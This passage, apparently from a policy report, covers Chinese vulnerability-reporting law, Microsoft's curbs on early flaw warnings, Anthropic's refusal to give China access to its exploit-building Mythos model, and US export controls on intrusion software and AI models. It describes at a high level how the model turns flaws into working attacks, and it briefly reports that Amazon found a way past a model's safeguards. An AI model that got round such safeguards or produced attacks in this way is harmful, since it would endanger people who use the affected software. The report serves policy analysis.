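The Ministry of State Security runs a separate database and recruits companies to supply it with flaws. The ministry had 151 suppliers in 2023. A top-tier supplier had to employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Intrinsec's *China vulnerabilities as a strategic resource* (2024) notes that submissions include proof-of-concept code and that better ones earn larger rewards. Twelve of the 19 Chinese MAPP members that The Wire China identified are suppliers, and ten of those are in the top tier.

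Several findings suggest that the ministry uses what it collects. In 2017 the American security company Recorded Future examined 300 flaws, including those with the most unusual publication delays. It concluded that the ministry probably held back serious ones while it assessed their value for hacking. A Chinese group exploited one of them, a Microsoft Office flaw, during the delay. The database's operators later changed the publication dates of at least 267 flaws, according to Recorded Future's *Chinese vulnerability data altered*, and it's hard to think of an innocent reason for doing so.

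There is less evidence about the 2021 rules themselves. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the rules a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend.

Cary and Del Rosso also acknowledge that central collection could help Chinese defenders. If security companies can read every report, they can start blocking attacks before a patch exists, which many American companies can't do. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access. They found that a Chinese public database of flaws in industrial equipment shrank from a few hundred new entries a year before the rules to ten in 2022. At least one foreign company was reporting its own flaws to the Chinese government but received no reports of flaws that others had found in its products.

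### Why an honest member can still be a leak

A non-disclosure agreement works if the company that signs it can choose to keep the secret. Expulsion was a sensible penalty in the DPTech case because Microsoft held the company responsible for what it had disclosed. The 2021 rules may take away a Chinese company's choice to keep such secrets. They clearly cover flaws the company discovers itself. They less clearly cover flaws Microsoft shares with it in confidence, but a cautious manager might report those too.

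Suppose a Chinese member with no wish to help hackers is notified on 3 July, five days before a patch on 8 July. If the law applies, the member must tell the industry ministry within 48 hours, by 5 July, and the details could reach an intelligence officer three days before the patch. Members with two weeks' warning would have had to report 12 days before the patch. With 24 hours' warning, the deadline falls a day after the patch, so a member could in principle wait and satisfy both Microsoft and the law. But a company that wants to please the ministry can report immediately.

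Microsoft can vet a member's products, staff and past conduct, but it won't learn from this what a ministry does with the reports. Some of the companies also have uncomfortable connections. Members of China's first patriotic hacking group founded NSFOCUS, for example. Mei Danowski, who writes about Chinese cybersecurity, told The Wire China that it was reasonable for Microsoft to choose such large, established companies if they weren't under sanctions. Even if Danowski is right, the companies are still subject to the reporting duty.

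The rules also cover foreign companies that do business in China, which on a plain reading includes Microsoft. If Microsoft reported the SharePoint flaw itself, the industry ministry could have known about it without help from a MAPP member.

### Less detail and less warning

Microsoft changed the programme in July 2025. Its spokesman David Cuddy told Bloomberg that the new limits covered members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments" (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). These members would no longer receive proof-of-concept code. Instead, Microsoft would send them "a more general written description" at the same time as the patch, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. The restriction depends on a country's law, so a Chinese company can't become exempt through good conduct.

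By July 2026, Microsoft's published rules gave these members general information six hours before the patch, slightly earlier than before, but still without the code. Its June 2026 list of programme members still included Alibaba, Baidu and several Chinese security firms.

| Tier in 2026 | Warning before the patch | Open to companies that must report flaws to a government? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Yes, but without proof-of-concept code |
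| Entry+ | 24 hours | No |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | No |
| Validate (by invitation) | Not published | No |

Chinese customers still get the patch at the same time as everyone else. Their security companies can still write blocking rules, but with 18 hours less than most members used to have. In summer, the notice usually arrives at an awkward time, 7 p.m. in Beijing, six hours before Microsoft releases the patches at 1 a.m. (10 a.m. Pacific time). Without the code, the engineers on duty have to write their own attack to test a rule properly. If they don't have time, the rule may miss some attacks or block legitimate traffic.

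Organisations that install patches slowly lose most from this. A hospital in Chengdu that takes two weeks to update its servers, for example, relies on the blocking rule until then, and its most likely attackers are ransomware gangs. Some of the Chinese members also have large businesses abroad, so the change can weaken protection for customers outside China.

Microsoft could have expelled the Chinese companies, but it would have lost whatever they report about attacks on their own customers. Adam Kozy, founder of the consultancy SinaCyber, told The Wire China that having them in the programme was still a good thing because it gave the United States more insight into what China could do. He also wanted China to face consequences for abusing the information, but Microsoft can't impose them on its own.

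A journalist at Security Conversations instead proposed suspending the two highest tiers for every member and keeping only the entry level. This would reduce the risk of leaks from companies in any country, but it would also take the longer warning away from customers of companies that had done nothing wrong.

Cutting the warning to six hours limits how long a leaked notice is useful before the patch comes out. Giving less detail in the notice is a less certain protection. In the SharePoint attacks, the intruders sent their requests to a part of the software called ToolPane, and an attacker could learn where to look from any description that lets a defender block those requests. The attacker would still have to work out how to exploit the flaw, but AI tools for finding flaws, which some developers now restrict, could make that much faster.

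An American AI laboratory could use the same method to warn a Chinese one about a flaw in software they both use. If the American laboratory patched its own servers before sending a general description of the flaw, Chinese intelligence would learn little it could use against that laboratory. The Chinese laboratory would stay exposed until the warning arrived, and any other American company that hadn't installed the patch would also be exposed. Details that rarely change, such as a building's layout, would still be unsafe to share after a delay.

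## The refused request for Chinese access to Claude Mythos

Microsoft's warnings told Chinese companies about flaws that had already been found and that Microsoft was about to repair. In April 2026 a representative of a Chinese think tank asked the American company Anthropic for access to something much more powerful, Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds flaws by itself. Anthropic refused. The model can also turn the flaws it finds into working attacks, so anyone given access for defence could also use it to attack.

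### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

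Anthropic didn't train the model specifically to do this. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. They also tested how well the model could turn flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla had fixed in the next version, into working attacks. Anthropic's next-best model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask it in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and have one by morning.

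*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says this ability to build complete attacks was one of the main reasons for restricting the model. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also confirmed that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks on a network by itself, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

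### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use the model too, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. Participants send their queries to Anthropic or to an American cloud service, so they don't need their own copy of the weights.

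On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing. The new members include suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic doesn't allow anyone in China to use its products, so a Chinese power company with just as many customers could not join.

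The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws after about a month, according to a May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws from a first scan with Mythos Preview, compared with 22 from an earlier scan with Opus 4.6. Mozilla concluded that the flaws in a program like Firefox are finite and that defenders can now find them all. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier judged that the technology favours defenders if they can write fixes and get them to users quickly. A commenter on his post noticed that the release notes for Firefox 150 credit Claude with finding only three flaws. Mozilla often groups several flaws into one entry, which may explain the difference.

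Repairs have come much more slowly. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and published what had happened to the flaws by 22 May:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
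| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers, some unchecked | about 530 |
| Of those, repaired | 75 |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. In June the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 repairs for 1,596 reported flaws, about 6 per cent. The figure is low partly because the reports were recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. Until a flaw is repaired, anyone else with a similar model could find and exploit it.

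### The meeting in Singapore

The New York Times reported the Chinese request on 12 May 2026, shortly before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. According to its report, which Ámbito's *China intentó acceder a un avanzado modelo de inteligencia artificial de Anthropic* summarises, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic to open Mythos to China during an April meeting in Singapore held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Anthropic turned her down. The newspaper's sources, who knew about the conversations, did not describe a formal request from the Chinese government.

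Beijing's role in the request has to be inferred. Officials on the White House's National Security Council saw the episode as a sign that China would try several routes to advanced American technology, and American officials thought the message probably had the Chinese government's backing. They may be right. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), in *美中AI競爭升溫* (2026), notes that governments often use Track II meetings like this one to test an idea before raising it formally. But a researcher worried about Chinese hospitals could have made the same request without instructions. Even if Beijing approved it, we wouldn't know from that whether it wanted to repair its own systems, attack someone else's, or both.

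Anthropic could refuse without settling the question because it already barred users in China. In September 2025 it had extended that ban to companies abroad that might be under Chinese control.

### The suspicion that a China-linked group got in

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. If the suspicion was correct, refusing the request in Singapore achieved much less than it seemed to.

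The public evidence is thin. It rests on one person familiar with the matter, who was cited by Semafor and then quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). Semafor said it was unclear which organisation had used the model, how it got in, or how the White House found out. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Fortune also describes a separate reason for the order, which is that Amazon had discovered a way past the model's safeguards.

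FutureSearch, a forecasting service, put the chance that a China-linked organisation had meaningful access at about 20 per cent. It thought the suspicion might concern SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company in Glasswing, and doubted that the company is China-linked in any useful sense. This forecast is only a judgement about public reports, but scepticism seems reasonable when nobody has publicly named the group. Still, a programme with about 200 members has the same weakness as Microsoft's, because a single careless or dishonest member could let an outsider use the model.

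### The case for refusing

Carlini and colleagues observed that the same improvements made Mythos better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic can monitor queries and block obvious attacks, but much legitimate defensive work looks just like preparation for an attack. A Chinese bank has good reason to scan Linux for flaws, since its servers run on it. Many American servers run on Linux too, so even an honest scan would produce a list of ways into both.

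China's 2021 reporting rules add to the problem by requiring companies that supply a product to report its flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The bank could keep its list to itself because it only runs the software. But a company that sells a Linux-based operating system in China would have to report the flaws it found in it, and intelligence officers could then get hold of them. Keeping Chinese companies out of Glasswing doesn't fully prevent this, since the rules also seem to cover Apple and Microsoft, which sell their products in China and can use Mythos on them.

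Access could also help a Chinese laboratory build its own model. Semafor raised the possibility of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A laboratory could do this without obtaining the weights, so weight security wouldn't prevent it.

China's intelligence services would benefit from access to Mythos even if they already employ people who can do what it does. Mozilla said it had not seen a single flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, but such researchers are scarce, and a service that spends months on each flaw would gain a lot from finding hundreds at once. It could also use Mythos to attack people who are slow to update, since the Firefox test showed how good the model is at turning a known flaw into an attack.

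A better objection is that refusal only delays access to such capabilities. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more in the long run, but think attackers could benefit more in the short term if laboratories release them carelessly. The delay is therefore useful only if defenders fix flaws in the meantime, and the figures for open-source software suggest that many of them can't do so quickly. That is a reason to pay for more maintainers, but it doesn't justify giving another state's hackers the same list of flaws sooner.

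### The Chinese objection

The Chinese complaint is that a private American company decides whose infrastructure gets protection. Criminals who will one day have tools like Mythos also threaten Chinese hospitals and power stations, which can't use the model to find their own weaknesses first. The Chinese technology outlet *Founder Park*, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, compared the arrangement to collecting protection money. In its satire, Anthropic decides who gets protected first by how much they pay and how well their values match its own. The article doesn't mention China directly, and ChinaTalk found that Chinese technology media were mostly respectful. One outlet defended the decision to keep Mythos from the public.

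Anthropic's announcement gave Chinese readers some reason for suspicion. In it, the company wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", and that it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. Stan (2026) reports in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that by August, Chinese officials privately feared Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon.

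But Chinese users benefit from Glasswing without belonging to it. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, a user in Wuhan can install the new version as easily as one in Ohio. The same is true of repairs to Linux, OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and of most repairs to Windows and the iPhone. One flaw, in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The fix protects Chinese bank customers whose devices use the library, once they get the update.

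Other Chinese systems gain little or nothing:

- **Chinese-made programs.** WeChat, the messaging and payment app, contains a great deal of code that Tencent wrote itself. Glasswing members have little reason to scan it, and Tencent can't join.
- **Modified versions of shared software.** Kylin, a Chinese operating system based on Linux, benefits from a Linux repair once its developers add it. Flaws in the parts they wrote themselves stay where they are.
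- **Specialised industrial equipment.** A controller that only Chinese factories use runs code that no foreign organisation depends on. It may also be hard to update, because somebody has to stop the machine.

This gap will probably grow. Beijing has pushed government offices and state companies to replace foreign software with domestic products, which makes them less dependent on American suppliers but also leaves them with fewer foreign fixes. Keeping source code secret won't make up for the missing fixes, since Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos can work backwards from a finished program without it.

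The gap makes the Chinese complaint partly right, but Mythos would be an awkward solution. A Chinese electricity company that wanted to scan its control software would have to send the code to an American company or cloud service. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to check for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A Chinese security official could reasonably see that as giving the United States a map of the power grid's weaknesses. Anthropic could avoid this only by giving China the weights, and then it couldn't monitor how they were used.

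Anthropic could help without giving anyone access by scanning software used mainly in China and reporting each flaw privately to the maker, as it does for open-source projects. The maker would have to inform the Chinese government, but that matters less when few Americans use the product. Chinese companies might still suspect that the NSA had seen the reports first, and would have no way to check.

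### The value of a rival's unrepaired flaws

The US government may have another reason to oppose such an arrangement. The NSA collects foreign intelligence partly by using security flaws to break into foreign systems. If an American company helped repair China's telephone exchanges, the NSA might lose a way of listening to Chinese officials. There is no public evidence that this played any part in Anthropic's refusal, which followed from a ban the company already had. But an official asked to approve sharing defensive tools with China would have to consider it, and would be unlikely to say so in public.

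The United States has a procedure for weighing this kind of interest, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of an undisclosed flaw submits it for review. Representatives of ten departments and agencies then decide whether to tell the product's maker or keep the flaw secret. Some, such as the Commerce Department, care mostly about protecting American businesses, while the CIA and the NSA may want to use the flaw in their operations. The representatives are supposed to favour disclosure unless the government has an overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. If they keep it secret, they have to reconsider every year.

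The reviewers consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely it is that somebody else will find the flaw. They weigh these against the intelligence the flaw could provide. Suppose the NSA finds one flaw in Linux and an equally serious one in a telephone exchange that only Chinese companies use. American hospitals, banks and government offices all run Linux, so the case for reporting the first flaw is strong. Reporting the second would protect hardly any Americans, and the NSA might lose a useful source. The procedure therefore gives the least protection to the same Chinese systems that gain nothing from Glasswing.

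It applies only to flaws that the government holds. It doesn't oblige Anthropic to tell the NSA what Mythos finds, and it doesn't decide which foreign companies may use the model. But it shows that leaving a rival's systems unrepaired can be a deliberate choice. China's Ministry of State Security appears to have delayed publishing serious flaws, which suggests that China has the same incentive.

Keeping flaws secret can also backfire. For years the NSA used a flaw in Windows without telling Microsoft. It told the company in early 2017, and Microsoft released a patch in March. The following month a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack code, and in May somebody used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and displayed a ransom demand. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals and Chinese universities because many of their computers still didn't have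 the patch.

AI models like Mythos make it riskier to keep a software flaw secret, since a criminal with a similar model may find the same one within months. A state also benefits from only some of its rival's security weaknesses. The NSA may want to get into a Chinese ministry, but it gains very little when a ransomware gang shuts down a Chinese hospital, and a gang that practises on Chinese hospitals can go on to attack American ones.

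### Defences made in China

Chinese defenders have had to rely mostly on Chinese tools. The security firm 360 has an AI system for tracing intruders, but it helps only after an attack has begun, whereas Mythos finds flaws beforehand. 360's account of its own product is also harder to assess than Mozilla's list of fixes.

China has been reducing its dependence on American technology. In May 2026 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek said its new model could run on chips from the Chinese electronics company Huawei, according to Liberty Times. Before Mythos, American officials had put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. Some now thought the gap had grown to between nine months and a year, which would mean a Chinese equivalent of Mythos in early 2027. Others warned against underestimating how quickly China had caught up before. *Founder Park* was more pessimistic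 about laboratories that are behind, arguing that once American companies stop selling their best models to the public, competitors can no longer learn from those models' outputs.

A Chinese model would have one advantage over access to Mythos for Chinese defenders, because an electricity company could run it on its own machines and scan its control software without sending code to the United States. Chinese intelligence could also use the model to look for flaws in American software, and Anthropic would be unable to see those searches.

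## Export controls, from intrusion software to AI models

Anthropic refused the Chinese request on its own authority. An American laboratory that wants to share security knowledge with a Chinese one also has to check export law, which covers software and information as well as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which of these a company needs a licence to send abroad. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for each violation.

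Export controls mostly do not cover information that a company makes public. An American engineer can post a design on a public website, where Chinese intelligence can find it, but may need a licence to send the same design to a trusted colleague in Shanghai if it has not been published.

### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (goods with civilian and military uses) that should be subject to export controls. The United States, Russia and most European countries belong to it, but China doesn't. The lists have no legal force until a member writes them into its own law, and each member decides which exports to allow.

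In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added hacking tools to their export control list. Researchers had found European spyware on the computers of activists in Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates, and several governments wanted to control such sales. The members defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. To meet the definition, the software must also extract data, change data, or make a program run instructions from outside.

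The controls cover products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They do not cover the intrusion software itself, so a traveller with a virus on a laptop does not break the law at the border. In export law, "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use something, which people can pass on in a document or a conversation.

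Security researchers objected mostly to the control on technology. A researcher who finds a software flaw often writes an attack to prove the flaw is real, then explains the attack to the software's maker. The explanation helps the maker repair the flaw, but it is also information about how to develop intrusion software.

The first American draft, in May 2015, made this problem worse. BIS proposed to require a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and to refuse most applications for tools that contained zero-day attacks. France faced the same requirement as China, although some close allies could expect a more favourable review. Google replied that it would need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws across borders in emails, bug reports and meetings. Later that year Hewlett-Packard, which then owned the Zero Day Initiative, pulled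 out of a Pwn2Own contest in Tokyo because licences were hard to get under Japan's version of the controls.

BIS dropped the draft, and the United States asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017, the members exempted two activities from the control on technology. *Vulnerability disclosure* means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. *Cyber incident response* means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both definitions depend on the recipient's job and the purpose of the exchange, so they can cover a Chinese engineer as well as a German one.

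The American version took effect in March 2022. It came with a licence exception, a standing permission to export without applying, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). For most countries ACE allows exports of the listed tools to private companies, but it is much narrower for China:

| Recipient in China | Explanation of a flaw or break-in, to help fix it | Listed software tool |
|---|---|---|
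| Private company | No licence | No licence if it is for fixing a flaw or responding to an incident |
| Private bank, insurer or hospital, or subsidiary of an American company | No licence | Usually no licence |
| Government body, or someone acting for one | No licence if the recipient is responsible for the fix | Licence |
| Organisation on the Entity List | Licence | Licence |

ACE never covers an exporter who has reason to know that somebody will use the tool to break into a system without its owner's permission. Microsoft complained that it would have to find out whether the researchers it worked with were acting for a government. That is hard to establish in China, where many companies and institutes have ties to the state.

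The Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence, even with ordinary technology that is not on a control list. Microsoft removed Huawei and Qihoo 360 from its early-warning programme because they were on the Entity List. When the Commerce Department added Huawei in 2019, it had to issue a temporary general licence so that Americans could keep telling the company about flaws in its equipment. The department later kept a narrower permission for the same purpose.

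### Deemed exports and published knowledge

Information can count as an export without leaving the country. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A Chinese engineer on a work visa can therefore need a licence to read a document that an American colleague may read freely. A Chinese engineer with a green card doesn't need one, because the rules treat US permanent residents like citizens.

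Published information falls outside these restrictions. Technology counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public, for example on an open website, in a library or at a conference open to any interested person, and has put no limits on passing it on. Authors may also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors and reviewers if they intend to publish it.

A related exemption covers fundamental research, meaning scientific work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Scientists can discuss such work with foreign colleagues before writing anything. They lose the exemption if they accept limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons, so a university group can lose it by agreeing to keep a laboratory's security methods secret.

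In May 2019 the IEEE, an international engineering society based in the United States, misjudged where these exemptions apply. It stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals because the company was on the Entity List. It let them back within days, after the Commerce Department clarified that the restrictions did not bar them from reviewing.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

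BIS first put model weights on its control list on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The new category, 4E091, covered closed (unpublished) weights from models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025). A company with 30,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about three months to reach that threshold.

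Exporting these weights required a licence for every destination. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse the rest. A licence exception let a company from the United States or one of the 18 keep weights in most other countries if the building was secure enough, but not in China.

BIS (2025) published the security conditions. The building had to meet the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and add further controls from the NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft also builds on. An outside assessor had to certify it every year. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Anyone in Beijing could read these requirements, but they are minimum standards, and details such as the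 lack of windows would not help a thief much.

Open weights were exempt, and they could also raise the threshold for controlling closed ones. BIS did not control a closed model if training it took fewer operations than would be needed to match the best published model. For example, if a company published a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer need a licence. This made sense because a rival gains little from stealing a model worse than one it can download. But it also let a Chinese company loosen an American control by publishing a good enough model.

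The rule let permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 favoured countries work with the weights without a deemed-export licence, whatever their nationality. BIS also did not restrict remote use, so the operators of approved data centres could let customers abroad query a model without receiving a copy.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that BIS stopped enforcing the rule but left its text in the regulations. 4E091 remained there unenforced for about 18 months after the announcement.

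### The directive to Anthropic

The government's next attempt to control an AI model went much further. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may allow. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

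Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter cited two legal grounds. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis. But it knew of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, including people unlikely to be working for Chinese military intelligence, such as a programmer in Toronto.

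Treating remote access as an export was also new. When a customer in Toronto sends a question to a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and the customer receives only the answer. BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using software remotely is not an export, because the provider does not send the customer any technology or source code. Cloud companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick signed the letter.

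There was a sensible argument for changing this view, since a hostile user of Mythos can do damage without obtaining the weights, and a law that protects only the weights doesn't prevent that. But that argument doesn't give the Commerce Department authority over remote access, and BIS had earlier supported a bill to extend its authority to cover it.

Anthropic's foreign staff lost access for two weeks to models that some of them had presumably helped build. They might have included an engineer working to close the gap that Amazon had found in Fable 5's safeguards. The 2025 rule covered the weights themselves, which are more dangerous to lose, but it had avoided this problem by exempting permanent employees.

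On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, a group of "trusted partners" and the partners' foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions would get access, according to a source cited in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI said the same day that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request.

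Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement completely on 30 June, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would bring Fable 5 back gradually and that Mythos 5 was cleared for release to American organisations.

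Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the directive on 23 June because its developers in Canada could no longer use Fable 5. It asked a judge to set the order aside, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI. Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the directive (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

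### The law in December 2026

BIS formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in a rule that is mainly about chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is small for AI training.

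The November rule could affect access to AI models, although it doesn't list any model or its weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites a passage in which BIS extends the licensing requirement to data centres whose customers provide AI models to Chinese companies. An American laboratory that served Chinese users from rented computers in Malaysia might therefore create a licensing problem for the data centre's operator. If it served them from Virginia, this requirement would not apply, because nobody would be exporting chips.

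The legal basis for controlling remote access is still weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote access to controlled items. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports do not cover China's use of American technology through the cloud, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

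The House of Representatives passed Lawler's bill, but it had not become law by 18 November. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other bills on chips and chip-making equipment to the annual defence act. If Congress also passes Lawler's bill, the Commerce Department could more easily defend another letter like the one Anthropic received. Until then, a laboratory has to plan for an order that would take effect on the day it arrived, even though it might not survive in court.

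Closed weights are still subject to export law after the removal of 4E091, probably as ordinary software or technology. A company can send such items to most foreign customers without a licence, but not to an organisation on the Entity List or to Chinese military intelligence. Anthropic's own policy is therefore the main thing that keeps its weights from ordinary Chinese companies.

### A paper, a briefing and a model

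A researcher at an American laboratory who invents a way to keep weights encrypted while a chip is using them can publish the method without a licence. Companies on the Entity List can then read it. Encryption code has special rules, but the researcher can usually publish that too. If the code uses non-standard encryption, the researcher must first email its location to BIS and the NSA. If the laboratory sends the unpublished method to a Chinese company, it will probably need a licence, because strong encryption technology is on the control list.

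That result does little harm here, because a good encryption method passes Kerckhoffs's test. But BIS does not check whether publication is wise. If the researcher added the laboratory's alarm thresholds in an appendix, the paper would still be exempt.

Suppose the same laboratory is investigating a criminal gang, finds a Chinese laboratory's files on the gang's server, and wants to tell the victim privately. If the victim is an ordinary private company, the exemption for incident response lets the Americans explain how the gang got in and which machines it controls. They can also send a copy of the program the gang uses to control its malware, because ACE covers listed tools for this purpose.

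If the victim is instead Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that has been on the Entity List since January 2025, the Americans need a licence even for the explanation, and the government can normally take up to 90 days to decide. In that time, a gang that copies 10 gigabytes a day would have taken 900 gigabytes, nearly all of a one-terabyte model. The Americans could avoid the delay by publishing everything they know, but the gang would read it too and could move to new servers the same afternoon.

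Even for the unlisted company, the law may restrict the wrong part of what the American laboratory shares. The victim will probably ask how the laboratory kept the same gang out. The Americans could usually answer without a licence, because ordinary facts about alarms, staff and buildings are not on the control list. Chinese intelligence might find that answer far more useful than the gang's control program, which the laboratory needs an exception to share.

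The third case is a Chinese hospital group that wants to use an American AI model to find flaws in its patient-record software. Under the old advisory opinions, its queries are not exports. From 12 to 30 June 2026, Anthropic would have needed a licence to answer them with Mythos 5. Since then, remote access alone has not required a licence.

Export controls may also apply to some of the model's answers. A report that helps the hospital's engineers fix a flaw fits the exemption for vulnerability disclosure, but detailed instructions for an attack that evades antivirus software might count as controlled technology if nobody needs them for the repair. A lawyer could judge one such answer, but a model may produce thousands a day. Because Anthropic bans users in China, it doesn't have to make these judgments about answers to them.

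If Anthropic published the weights of Mythos, they would fall outside the export regulations on the usual reading, since published software is exempt. Both a hospital and the Chinese army could then run the model. The Commerce Department would surely try to prevent publication, but it is unclear which export rule it could use.

### Why the law favours publication

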